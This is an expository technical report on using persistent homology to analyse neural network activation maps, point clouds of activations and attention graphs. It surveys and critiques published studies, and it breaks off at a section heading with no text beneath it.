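# Persistent homology of neural network activation maps

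## Activation maps, components and holes

Persistent homology measures the shape of data by tracking the separate pieces and holes of a shape that grows as a threshold moves. It comes from algebraic topology, the branch of mathematics that attaches algebraic quantities to shapes. An activation map is a grid of numbers giving the responses of one learned filter in a neural network at every position of one input image. The cells above a chosen value form a shape whose pieces and any holes can be counted, though it is harder to work out what we can learn about the network from those counts.

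### From an image to a stack of maps

A digital colour photograph is a block of numbers, with a width and height in pixels and three channels for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network passes this block through a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new block. In a lecture on such networks, Maji (2026) takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels and a filter of 5 by 5 by 3. The filter is a block of 75 weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. To get one output value, the network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits into 28 positions across the image and 28 down it, so the result is a grid of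 28 by 28 numbers.

That grid is an activation map, usually after a simple function is applied to each number separately. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

A different filter gives a different grid of the same size. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains that a layer can use any number of filters, and that the resulting maps together form its output. Six filters give a block of 28 by 28 by 6. Each of the six grids is called a channel, a word first used for the colours of an image. Each filter in the next layer must then have six slices, one for each incoming map. The filter applies each slice to its own map and adds the six results cell by cell to make one new map. From the second layer on, every map can therefore combine all the maps in the previous layer.

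Width and height usually shrink through the network while the number of channels grows. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, an input of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as a block of 7 by 7 by 2,048, which is 2,048 activation maps of 49 cells each (Cao and Wu, 2021, *A Random CNN Sees Objects*).

There are two natural ways to divide such a block, and they lead to different kinds of topology. In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) write the block's size as c × n × m, for c channels and nm positions. The values of all the channels at one position form a list of c numbers, while the values of one channel at all positions form an n × m grid, the activation map. Purvine and her co-authors study the lists, as points in c-dimensional space. Only the grid has neighbouring cells, which give it regions and holes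 visible in a picture.

*Neural Activation Constellations* (2015) starts from the observation that the response patterns of individual late channels can correspond to whole objects or to parts of them. Its method derives a sharper map from each channel and takes the point of highest value as the proposed location of a part. This works for finding parts, but the maximum only gives the location of one peak. It doesn't show whether there is a second peak, or whether the region of high activation is a blob or a ring.

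### Components, holes and Betti numbers

Homology describes a flat shape in two parts. H0 counts the connected pieces, or components, and H1 counts the holes. These counts are called Betti numbers and written β₀ and β₁. A filled disc has one component and no hole, so its (β₀, β₁) is (1, 0). Two discs side by side have (2, 0), a ring has (1, 1), and a capital B drawn with a thick pen has (1, 2).

Bending or stretching a shape leaves its homology unchanged, as *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* (Otter, Porter and colleagues, 2017) points out. Rings therefore have the same Betti numbers whether they are three pixels wide or fill the image, and whether they are round or square.

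Holes are harder to count than components, because a hole is a place where the shape is absent and the algebra can only describe the shape itself. The solution is to look for closed loops that do not enclose a filled region. Coskunuzer and Akçora (2024), in *Topological Methods in Machine Learning*, use the example of a square outline with four corners and four edges. The boundary of an edge is the sum of its two end points, and any point that occurs twice cancels. Two edges in a row, from v₀ to v₁ and from v₁ to v₂, therefore have the boundary v₀ + v₂, because v₁ cancels. All four edges together have boundary zero, because every corner occurs twice. Sets of edges with zero boundary are called cycles, and the outline has exactly one, the full loop.

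If someone now fills in the square, the loop is still a cycle, but it has become the boundary of a filled region and should no longer count as a hole. Hence the definition:

H1 = (cycles of edges) / (boundaries of filled regions)

The division sign means that two cycles count as the same when they differ only by the boundary of something filled, and β₁ is the number of independent cycles that remain. The bare outline has β₁ = 1 − 0 = 1, and the filled square has β₁ = 1 − 1 = 0. The number of components, β₀, is calculated in the same way. Both shapes have four corners, and the boundaries of the four edges give three independent relations between them (the fourth follows from the other three), so β₀ = 4 − 3 = 1.

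### Following every threshold

An activation map is a grid of values and becomes a shape only after someone picks a threshold. Suppose that a channel gives this map, five cells high and seven wide:

```
0  0  0  0  0  0  0
0  7  7  8  0  0  0
0  6  1  9  2  5  0
0  7  7  8  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0  0  0
```

The activation map has a ring of strong responses around a weak centre, with a smaller peak to the right. Its Betti numbers depend on the activation threshold.

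| Keep cells of at least | Cells kept | Components (β₀) | Holes (β₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

Every row correctly describes the same map, but the descriptions differ. A common rule is to cut at the mean, here about 1.9, which gives one component with one hole and merges the lower peak with the rest. A cut at 7 misses the hole as well, because the ring is still open on its left side.

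Otter and her co-authors note that there is no clear way to choose a parameter such as the threshold in advance, so persistent homology uses many values or all of them. Lowering the threshold only adds cells, so each shape contains the one before it. This growing sequence of shapes is called a filtration. Because the shapes are nested, one can follow an individual component or hole from one shape into the next, which a table of counts does not allow. The table lists a hole at thresholds 6, 5 and 2, and the filtration shows that it is the same hole each time.

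In the example, the hole appears at 6, when the last cell of the ring is added, and disappears at 1, when the centre fills. These values are its birth and death, and the absolute difference between them, 5, is its lifetime. The lower peak starts a separate component at 5. At 2, a single cell connects it to the ring. By convention, the component born later dies when two merge, so this one has a lifetime of 3. The component born at 9 never merges into an older one, so it never dies. A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Here, the diagram for components has a point at (5, 2) and a mark for the component that never dies, and the diagram for holes has a point at (6, 1). A point near the diagonal, where birth equals death, represents a short-lived feature.

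Lifetime here is a difference between activation values and has nothing to do with width. The lesser peak is a single cell.

The procedure works on any grid of numbers, not only neural network activations. *CuMPerLay* (2025) describes applying it separately to the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, with the threshold moving either upwards or downwards.

The standard source for persistence is *Topological Persistence and Simplification* (Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian, 2002), but the idea had earlier forms. According to the survey *Persistent Homology* (Edelsbrunner and Morozov, 2012), Patrizio Frosini and collaborators introduced size functions in 1990, which are equivalent to the part of persistence that tracks connected components, and Vanessa Robins described persistent homology groups in 1999. Edelsbrunner, Letscher and Zomorodian developed the idea independently in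 2000, along with a fast algorithm and the persistence diagram. They wanted a principled way to simplify shapes formed by growing a ball around each point in a three-dimensional set. They ranked the pieces, tunnels and voids by lifetime and removed the briefest first. For most of the paper they measured lifetime in steps of the filtration, but activation maps need a second version they defined, which uses the difference between the values at which cells enter. They remarked that this version suits density functions but did not develop it further.

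They also started the habit of calling whatever the simplification removed topological noise and whatever stayed a feature. Coskunuzer and Akçora teach students to interpret intervals the same way. In their example, a cavity that lasts from 0.3 to 9.7 is probably important and one that lasts from 4.2 to 4.6 is probably noise. Otter and colleagues warn that this interpretation is widespread but not correct in general, and cite applications in which the short and medium-length intervals are the informative ones. The warning is relevant to activation maps because a filter that responds faintly to a real part of an object produces a short-lived component, while one isolated cell with an extreme value produces a long-lived one.

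### What a long-lived feature could mean

Suppose the input is a photograph of a bicycle wheel and one channel's map has a hole with a long lifetime. What have we learned about the network?

A prominent hole in an activation map may show nothing about what the network has learned, because it may come from the photograph. A filter that copied brightness would turn a bright wheel rim into a ring of high values, and the diagram would then measure the picture indirectly. The hole may also owe its prominence to the architecture, the arrangement of layers and functions that the designers fix before training. Convolution keeps neighbouring places next to each other, and ReLU sets every negative response to zero, whatever the weights are. The interesting possibility is that training produced the hole, because the filter came to respond to wheels or rims from the images and labels that the network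 learned from. All three explanations can apply to the same hole. A claim about what the network has learned depends on the contribution of training, which the diagram does not separate from the other two.

A network's architecture can locate objects almost as well without training as with it. Cao and Wu took ResNet-50 with random weights, added up its 2,048 final maps into a single grid and marked the cells above the mean as the object. They counted a result as correct when the intersection of the predicted and true boxes was at least half their union. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the random network was right 48.2% of the time and the trained one 51.9%. On a collection of bird photographs the figures were 41.8% and 44.8%, so training added only three or four points in each case. Some of the random network's accuracy comes from the choice of photographs, since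 many have one prominent object and a box around the whole image is already a fair guess.

Their explanation is that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLU outputs zero there more often. The evidence is mixed. Replacing ReLU with a sigmoid, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, cut the random network's score on the birds to 22.6%. But softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that never outputs an exact zero, raised it to 51.6%. The finding seems better supported than the explanation. It also concerns the sum of all the channels at one threshold, and a single channel may behave differently. Still, a strong connected region over an object may not be a result of training, since an untrained network produced something similar.

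*Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (Kim, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an effect that does depend on training. Closure is the tendency of human vision to complete a figure from fragments, as when three well-placed corners look like a triangle. The team gave a network called Inception three kinds of image: complete triangles, aligned corners and disordered corners. They tested whether the network's internal representation of the complete triangle was closer to that of the aligned corners than to that of the disordered ones. The representation was a list of 2,048 numbers from near the end of the network, so the team was not looking for a closed loop in an activation map, but their comparisons are still useful here.

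After training on natural photographs, the network showed a clear closure effect, which grew as the visible edges got longer. The same network with random weights showed a weaker effect. After training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels, it showed none, so training can remove the closure effect as well as strengthen it. Kim and her co-authors also trained a copy on intact photographs with shuffled labels. Closure was weaker than with true labels but still present, which suggests that some of what training contributed came from the structure of the pictures rather than their labels.

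## Deciding which object to measure

The bicycle-wheel example treated one channel's response to one photograph as a surface over the picture, high where the filter responded strongly. Most published work on "the topology of activations" measures a different object. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) sorts the field into studies of network structure, input and output spaces, internal representations and activations, and training. The third group is the largest, but the survey deals mainly with fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. A layer's output in such a network is a plain list of numbers, so there are no activation maps. Researchers usually turn these activations into a cloud of points or a weighted graph, and few studies measure hidden maps directly.

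### Three objects with one name

A single activation map is a height function on a grid, and its components and holes are regions of the image. For one filter and one image, the diagram shows how many separate regions the filter responds to and whether any of them encloses a gap.

A point cloud is usually built from many inputs. If a layer outputs 512 numbers for each image, each image gives a point in 512-dimensional space, and a thousand images give a thousand points. The points don't come with predefined neighbours, so the usual approach is to build a Vietoris-Rips complex. For a chosen scale ε, this complex has an edge between every two points at most ε apart and a filled triangle wherever all three sides are present (and likewise for larger groups). Raising ε from zero gives a filtration, and this report calls its persistent homology point-cloud persistence.

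At ε = 0 every point is a separate component. Two components merge when ε reaches the shortest distance between them, so a component is a cluster of inputs with similar activations. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) notes that tracking these merges gives essentially the same information as single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest clusters.

A hole in a point cloud is a ring of points around an empty region. Four points at the corners of a unit square form a loop at ε = 1, when the sides appear, and the loop fills at ε = √2, when the diagonals complete the triangles. In activations, a hole means that the inputs form a circle in which each resembles the next. Pictures of a digit turned through a full rotation might do this, and Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) used rotated digits as one test case in *Learning Coherent Representations*. They also point out that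 a table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, contains two point clouds. The rows are points in the space of features and the columns are points in the space of inputs, and the two clouds usually have very different topology. Anyone who reports the topology of a point cloud therefore has to state what the points are.

The vertices of a weighted graph are neurons or tokens (the pieces of text or image that a transformer processes). The weight of an edge measures how strongly one vertex acts on another for a given input, and the filtration adds the strongest edges first. A component is a group of vertices linked by strong edges, and a hole is a closed chain of strong edges. The graph shows which connections the input uses and how strongly.

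How long a hole in a graph lasts depends on a convention. If the complex contains only vertices and edges, loops accumulate and never fill:

β₁ = edges − vertices + components

A graph of seven tokens with all 21 possible edges has 21 − 7 + 1 = 15 independent loops. The Vietoris-Rips rule fills each triangle as soon as its sides are present, so under it the same seven tokens end with no loops.

The small map from the previous section, with its ring of strong responses and its lesser peak, shows how much these objects can differ. On the grid, it has one hole with a lifetime of 5 and a separate component that starts at the peak. Without the grid, its 35 values can be treated as points on a number line, where they fall at 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. At ε = 1 they form two clusters, one from 0 to 2 and one from 5 to 9, which merge at ε = 3. There is no hole at any scale, because points on a line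 cannot surround anything. The lesser peak joins the ring's cluster because 5 is close to 6, although a weak cell separates the peak from the ring on the grid.

### The adjacency test

A cubical complex, the grid-based shape that persistent homology uses for images, joins two cells when they are side by side in an array. It is suitable only if neighbouring cells are also related in some meaningful way outside the array. One way to check is to ask whether shuffling the cells would lose anything of interest. If it wouldn't, any regions and holes in the complex come from an arbitrary layout.

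Adjacency is meaningful in a convolutional channel because neighbouring cells summarise overlapping parts of the picture. When a 5 by 5 filter moves by one pixel, 20 of the 25 pixels it covers stay the same. Neighbouring cells in deeper layers also summarise overlapping parts of the picture, and the overlaps are larger.

A vision transformer's grid of patches is also suitable, because each patch has a definite place in the image. Athreya and Rosen used ViT-B/16, which cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every patch. Taking the same entry from each list and putting it at the patch's position in the image gives a 14 by 14 map. The transformer itself works on an unordered collection of patches with position information attached, and every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on.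 A high value at one position may therefore depend on something at the far side of the image. Any extra token without a place in the image has to be left out of the grid.

Reshaping a hidden vector into a square image doesn't work, because the order of its units is arbitrary. In *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with 784 inputs followed by a layer of 128 units and several of 64. The 784 inputs are the pixels of a 28 by 28 picture and can be arranged back into it. The 64 activations of a hidden layer would also fit into an 8 by 8 square, but nothing makes the third unit a neighbour of the fourth. Swapping the third unit with the fortieth, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs the same but changes the square, and may change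 its persistence diagram. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to order 64 units, and no reason to prefer any of them. The same objection rules out stacking the channels of a convolutional layer into a three-dimensional grid, because their order is also arbitrary.

Treating an attention matrix as an image is questionable, because adjacent cells are not always related. A transformer layer has several attention heads, which separately move information between tokens. Each head has its own matrix, in which the cell in row i and column j is the weight token i gives to token j. In text, word order gives adjacency some meaning. For example, a head that links every word to the next one produces a diagonal stripe. But the cells (2, 9) and (9, 2) concern the same two words and lie far apart. In a vision transformer with 14 patches to a row, the fourteenth and fifteenth patches are neighbours in the matrix, though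 they come from opposite edges of the image. A ring-shaped region in the matrix would also be a ring of token pairs, which has no obvious interpretation. Researchers therefore usually convert the matrix into a graph, in which the order of the tokens makes no difference.

### Graphs of tokens and neurons

*Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) used graphs of the attention between tokens to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The distance between two tokens was 1 minus the larger of their two attention weights, so strong attention meant a short distance. In the paper's example, "There is snowing today", one head mostly linked each token to the next, and its strongest edges formed a chain. Another head linked every token to the end-of-sentence marker, forming a star. Lowering the attention threshold to 0.05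 added a loop to the chain, while the star had no loops.

The lifetimes of the components depend only on the edge weights in the strongest tree connecting all the tokens, so a chain and a star with equal weights would have identical component diagrams. Cherniavskii and colleagues compensate by separately measuring how closely each head matches familiar attention patterns.

They then trained simple classifiers on the topological features and compared them with fine-tuned language models, using the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. On the English development set, adding the features raised BERT's score from 0.580 to 0.725. On sentences from outside the original sources, the score rose only from 0.536 to 0.565. With one Italian model, the development score rose from 0.397 to 0.683, but the test score fell from 0.434 to 0.398. The features contain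 grammatical information, but the largest gains did not carry over to new sentences.

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) used components to detect answers that the text in the prompt does not support. They defined the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight and set all distances within the prompt to zero, so that the prompt is a single component from the start. The sum of the component lifetimes is then the smallest total length of links that connects every answer token to the prompt. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first has an attention weight of 0.9 to the prompt, so its distance is 0.1. The second has a weight of 0.3 to the prompt but 0.8 to the first token, so its shortest link has length 0.2. The total is 0.3. A higher total means the answer is more weakly connected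 to the prompt.

Bazarova and colleagues used a small labelled sample to choose up to ten attention heads, then averaged the heads' scores. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance. For Mistral-7B, the AUC was 0.96 on one question-answering collection but 0.60 on news summaries. On another set of summaries it was 0.66, below the 0.71 of a simple measure of the model's uncertainty.

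For graphs of neurons, the main example is Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*. Between each pair of consecutive layers they draw an edge from unit i to unit j with weight

|W(i, j) · x(i)|

where x(i) is the activation of unit i and W(i, j) is the learned weight of the connection. The product is the size of the contribution that i makes to j for this input. They keep only the maximum spanning tree, which is the heaviest set of edges that connects all the units without a loop. The sorted weights of this tree are the diagram, so it covers components and leaves out holes altogether.

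The method compares a new input's diagram with the average diagram of the training inputs in the class that the network predicts. The distance is the square root of the mean squared difference between the sorted weights. For the lists 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, the distance is √(0.08/3), or about 0.16. The topological uncertainty of the input is this distance averaged over the layers.

Lacombe and colleagues tested whether high topological uncertainty identifies images unlike the training data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories, and tested it on images from other datasets. On handwritten digits, topological uncertainty had an AUC of 0.947, against 0.583 for a baseline that used the network's confidence in its answer. The AUCs were 0.658 and 0.276 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.573 and 0.326 on textures. The baseline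 was worse than chance on both of these datasets. Reversing its rankings would give 0.724 and 0.674, which is better than topological uncertainty, but a user would have to know in advance to reverse them.

Researchers also disagree about how widely the method applies. Lacombe and colleagues present it only for networks in which each layer feeds only the next, but say that it generalises. Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, object that graphs between consecutive layers cannot represent skip connections, which carry information past one or more layers and are common in modern networks, including the ResNet family. One could add edges for these connections, but the resulting graph would be different and would need its own tests.

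### Point clouds from layer to layer

The best-known claim about topology in neural networks is that point clouds become topologically simpler from layer to layer. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) made this claim in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, using artificial data with known shapes. In the simplest set, one class fills nine separate discs and the other fills the region around them, which has nine holes. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until the networks classified every training point correctly and misclassified only about 0.01% of new points.

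After each layer they counted the components and holes of one class at a fixed scale. They measured distance in steps along a graph that linked each point to its nearest neighbours, so that stretching alone would not affect the counts. The nine discs merged into one component on the way to the output, sooner with ReLU than with tanh, a smooth function that squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. They argue that ReLU can collapse whole regions because it gives many different inputs the same output, while tanh is reversible in exact arithmetic and cannot change the topology. They attribute the changes in tanh networks to rounding errors. The step from 15 units to 2 at the end of most of these networks could also be a cause, since projecting into fewer dimensions can merge separate regions.

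They then reduced each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 50 numbers and trained networks to distinguish zeros from the other digits. The table gives the sum of β₀, β₁ and β₂ for the zeros, where β₂ counts enclosed cavities.

| Layer | ReLU, scale 1.5 | tanh, scale 1.5 | ReLU, scale 2.5 | tanh, scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 525 | 525 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 106 | 356 | 6 | 2 |
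| 5 | 6 | 145 | 1 | 14 |
| 8 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The simplification is dramatic at a scale of 1.5. At 2.5 there is little to simplify, and the tanh network's sum rises as well as falls. At 3.5 the sum is 1 almost everywhere. Some simplification is also nearly inevitable, because a network that separates two classes almost perfectly has to map each class to its own end of the output. How early the merging happens is more informative.

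Wheeler and colleagues repeated the nine-disc experiment with 100 ReLU networks and came to a different conclusion. They studied the class with nine holes and saved each network at several stages of training. They measured complexity by the norm of the persistence landscape, which converts a persistence diagram into functions and gives long-lived features more weight. Complexity did not fall at each layer, and it often rose as training made the network more accurate. Ten networks trained on MNIST gave the same two results, although for these the team pooled all the digits and used a variant of homology that examines the shape around the centre of the point cloud. The differences between stages of training were significant in permutation tests, which compare an observed difference with those produced by random relabelling.

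Wheeler and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier study, but the two teams measured different quantities. Naitzat and colleagues counted features at one scale. In the nine-disc experiment, Wheeler and colleagues used straight-line distances, rescaled each cloud so that its two furthest points were 1 apart, and scored it by its landscape norm, which gives larger features a higher score. For a single loop, the norm grows as the lifetime to the power of 1.5, so quadrupling the lifetime multiplies the norm by eight while β₁ stays at 1. One layer can therefore have fewer holes than another but a higher complexity score. Both studies used small, fully connected networks, and they matter now mainly as the start of a line of research.

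Datta and colleagues continued this line of work by studying how ResNet-18, a convolutional network, arranges unfamiliar images. They represented each image by the 512 numbers the network computes just before the final classification. From each collection they drew 150 images at random, calculated the average lifetime of the components, and repeated this 50,000 times. The table gives the ranges that contained 95% of the results.

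| Network | Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 1.452–1.586 | 1.529–1.719 | 2.272–2.460 (CIFAR-100) |
| Trained on MNIST | 1.000–1.118 | 0.996–1.113 | 1.303–1.460 (EMNIST) |

The average lifetimes clearly separated the two groups. The average lifetime is the average length of the links in the shortest tree that connects the points, so the unfamiliar images lay further apart. The maximum lifetimes overlapped, and the holes were short-lived and did not distinguish the groups. Datta and colleagues conclude that the network fails to simplify unfamiliar inputs. But CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories and CIFAR-10 has ten, and that alone could make the CIFAR-100 samples more scattered. Datta and colleagues also examined only one layer, so they did not observe the simplification taking place. The result describes batches of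 150 images and does not provide scores for individual images.

Athreya and Rosen compared layers by passing 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each class, through ViT-B/16. They tracked the components using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors but not their lengths. For each class, they found the cluster with the most members of that class and counted those members. Homogeneity is the sum of these counts divided by 200, so it is 10/200 = 0.05 when every image is its own cluster. Homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then reached 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11.

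That rise may be abrupt partly because of how they chose the scale. They picked the ε that maximised a score of 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity, where purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster. Two hundred clusters of one image each have perfect purity and score 0.715. A fairly good grouping with a purity of 0.6 and a homogeneity of 0.8 scores only 0.66, so the method would choose the single-image clusters instead and report a homogeneity of 0.05. Images of the same class may therefore start to group together some layers before the reported homogeneity rises.

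They also compressed the network by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, and homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They take this as evidence of damage that accuracy does not reflect. However, the uncompressed network had scored 0.77 at the same layer in the first analysis, so homogeneity seems to vary by several hundredths without compression.

In *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*, Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the question to networks that repeatedly adjust their activations to reduce prediction errors between layers. These networks can also run in reverse, from a label to a plausible input. They trained 30 copies of each design on the nine-disc data, all with eight hidden layers. To find when simplification happens, they calculated the average layer at which components disappear, weighted by how many disappear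 there. If β₀ runs 9, 9, 5, 7, 1 from the input to layer 4, they count four losses at layer 2 and four more at layer 4, which gives an average of 3. They compare each layer with the lowest count so far, so the rise from 5 to 7 has no effect, and the measure leaves out the kind of increase that Wheeler and colleagues emphasised.

On this measure, predictive coding networks simplified 3.6 layers later on average than ordinary networks of the same shape. Larger ones simplified later than smaller ones, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.79. Designs that simplified later also had lower reconstruction error (a correlation of −0.58). Shaw and colleagues suggest that early merging destroys information that reconstruction needs. That is plausible, but size could explain both effects, since a larger network may reconstruct better whatever its topology. Their MNIST experiments covered only a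 few designs and did not report reconstructions, which were unstable or poor.

### Activation maps as point clouds

Some studies convert activation maps into a point cloud and measure that. In *Analyzing and interpreting convolutional neural networks using latent space topology*, López González, Gómez Silva and colleagues (2024) treat each pixel in a convolutional layer's maps as a point whose coordinates are the values of all the channels at that pixel. A block of 28 by 28 by 6 gives 784 points in six dimensions, whereas the method of the previous section would give six separate grids. They summarise the persistent homology of these points in what they call Latent Landscapes. They used these summaries to compare two networks that label every pixel of agricultural images, and to follow VGG-16, an image classifier, layer by layer on CIFAR-10. They report agreement with two established methods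 for finding the parts of an image that influence an output.

A component in a latent landscape is a set of positions with similar responses across the channels, wherever those positions are. Two patches of sky on either side of a tree can belong to one component, while in a single map the tree may separate them. A hole is a cycle of response patterns and need not correspond to a ring in the picture. The filtration does not use information about which pixels are adjacent, although a pixel's surroundings affect its values because each filter covers a patch.

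Purvine and colleagues kept even less of the spatial layout. From each of 1,000 images, they took only the position whose vector of channel values was longest, so each layer became a cloud of 1,000 points. They compared the persistence diagrams of different layers in 100 copies of ResNet-18 initialized with different random weights. The pattern of distances between layers was almost the same in every copy, with an average correlation of about 0.91. This is good evidence that the topology of such clouds is reproducible. It doesn't show whether any individual map is reproducible, because the calculation doesn't use the positions of the 1,000 responses.

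Flattening all of an image's maps into one long vector does not solve the problem. The vector keeps every value, but the distance between two such vectors does not change when the entries of both are reordered in the same way.

### Why the findings do not transfer to single maps

The topology of a point cloud and the topology of the maps it comes from can change independently. Shuffling the 784 positions of the earlier 28 by 28 by 6 block in the same way in all six maps leaves the set of 784 points unchanged, so its persistence diagram stays the same. But the shuffle scatters the cells of each map and breaks up its regions and rings.

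The topology of the maps can also change while the point-cloud diagram stays the same. Replacing two of the maps, a and b, with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 rotates and reflects the six-dimensional space, which preserves all distances between the points and therefore the diagram. But if a is a ring and b is an equally strong disc that exactly fills its hole, the first new map is a filled disc with no hole. A simpler point cloud therefore does not imply simpler maps.

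In most of the studies above, a whole image is one point, and a single point has no topology beyond being one component. Naitzat and colleagues therefore call it misguided to explain a network by following one picture of a cat through its layers, and argue for studying all the pictures of cats together. They are right if the question is how a network separates cats from everything else. Their objection is weaker if the question is where a particular filter responds in a particular picture, because a cloud of whole images doesn't include locations within a picture.

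Graphs also differ from activation maps. Lacombe and colleagues' edges combine an activation with a learned weight, and an attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens, so a connected component does not correspond to a region of the image in either case.

Even an identical trend could have a different cause. The number of components in single maps could fall towards the end of a network because the maps get smaller, rather than because classes merge. The final maps of ResNet-50 have only 49 cells each, so they have room for far fewer separate regions than the larger, earlier maps, with or without training.

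## Building the complex and choosing the direction of the threshold

The number of separate regions that can fit in a map of 49 cells depends on whether two cells that touch only at a corner count as connected. That rule comes from how the software turns the grid of numbers into a shape. The user also has to choose whether the threshold starts from the strongest responses, as in the earlier example of the ring and the lesser peak, or from the weakest. That choice determines whether a region of high activation appears in the diagram as a component or as a hole.

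### Cells and their faces

In the literature on cubical complexes, "pixel" means an entry of the grid, and "cell" means only a piece of the shape. A flat grid has three kinds of cell. A vertex is a point, an edge is a segment of length 1 between two neighbouring vertices, and a square is the region inside four edges. The faces of an edge are its two end points, and the faces of a square are its four edges and four corners.

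Bleile, Garin and colleagues (2021), in *The Persistent Homology of Dual Digital Image Constructions*, define a cubical complex as a set of such cells that contains every face of each of its members. Without this rule the algebra of holes would break down, because the boundary of a square could include an edge that the shape lacks. In a filtration the rule has to hold at every threshold, so a cell may enter together with its faces or after them, but never before. If f(σ) is the value at which the cell σ enters as the threshold rises, then

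f(face) ≤ f(cell)

for every cell and each of its faces. An activation map supplies one number per pixel, which is not enough to say when every vertex, edge and square enters. There are two standard ways to fill in the rest.

### Pixels as vertices or pixels as squares

In the V-construction each pixel is a vertex. An edge links two pixels that are side by side or one above the other, and a square spans a block of two by two pixels. The pixel values say when the vertices enter, and every other cell takes the highest value among its corners:

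f(σ) = max of the pixels at the corners of σ

In the T-construction each pixel is a square, and the edges and vertices are the lines and points where the squares meet. The pixel values say when the squares enter, and every other cell takes the lowest value among the squares it belongs to:

f(σ) = min of the pixels whose squares contain σ

Both formulas follow from the rule about faces. An edge in the V-construction can enter only when both of its endpoints are present, which happens at the maximum of their values. An edge in the T-construction must be present as soon as one of its squares enters, and Glisse (2026) points out in *Persistent Homology on GPU for 1d and 2d Cubical Filtrations* that the minimum of the squares' values is the latest value that allows this. For a map of five by seven pixels, the V-construction has 35 vertices, 58 edges and 24 squares, and the T-construction has 48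 vertices, 82 edges and 35 squares.

The smallest grid on which the two disagree has four pixels:

```
0  1
1  0
```

In the V-construction, the two zeros enter as separate vertices at threshold 0. Each of the four edges has a 0 at one end and a 1 at the other, so all of them enter at 1, as does the square. There are therefore two components at 0, one of which dies at 1. The T-construction has nine vertices, and the middle one is a corner of all four squares. It takes the minimum of their values, 0, so it connects the two zero squares as soon as they appear, and there is only ever one component. Neither construction gives a hole.

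So a pixel has four neighbours in the V-construction and eight in the T-construction. The difference can be large. Suppose a filter responds to a slanting contour, and its 7 by 7 map has ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the strongest responses entering first, the V-construction gives seven components, six of which die at 0, while the T-construction gives a single line. Or take four strong pixels around a weak one, with weak corners:

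```
0  1  0
1  0  1
0  1  0
```

If strong responses again enter first, the T-construction gives one component with a hole, while the V-construction gives four components and no hole. The choice of construction therefore determines whether the ring is detected.

Bleile and colleagues say that the choice between the T- and V-constructions matters most when an image has structure about as fine as the grid. The early maps of a convolutional network are usually large compared with the shapes in them, but the final maps of ResNet-50 are 7 by 7 pixels, so pixels that touch only at a corner can make up much of the structure. Glisse gives the largest possible number of components in the T-construction of an H by W grid as ⌊(H+1)/2⌋ × ⌊(W+1)/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 16 for a 7 by 7 map, while the V-construction allows 25, because no two pixels of the same colour on a chequerboard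 share a side.

Under a 5 by 5 filter, diagonal neighbours share 16 of their 25 input pixels, and direct neighbours share 20. Diagonal neighbours are therefore related almost as closely, which is a mild argument for the T-construction but not enough to show that it is the right choice. Both constructions are quick to compute. A component or hole that appears in only one of them depends on pixels meeting at a corner, so a claim about what the network has learned should not be based on it.

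### Which construction a library uses

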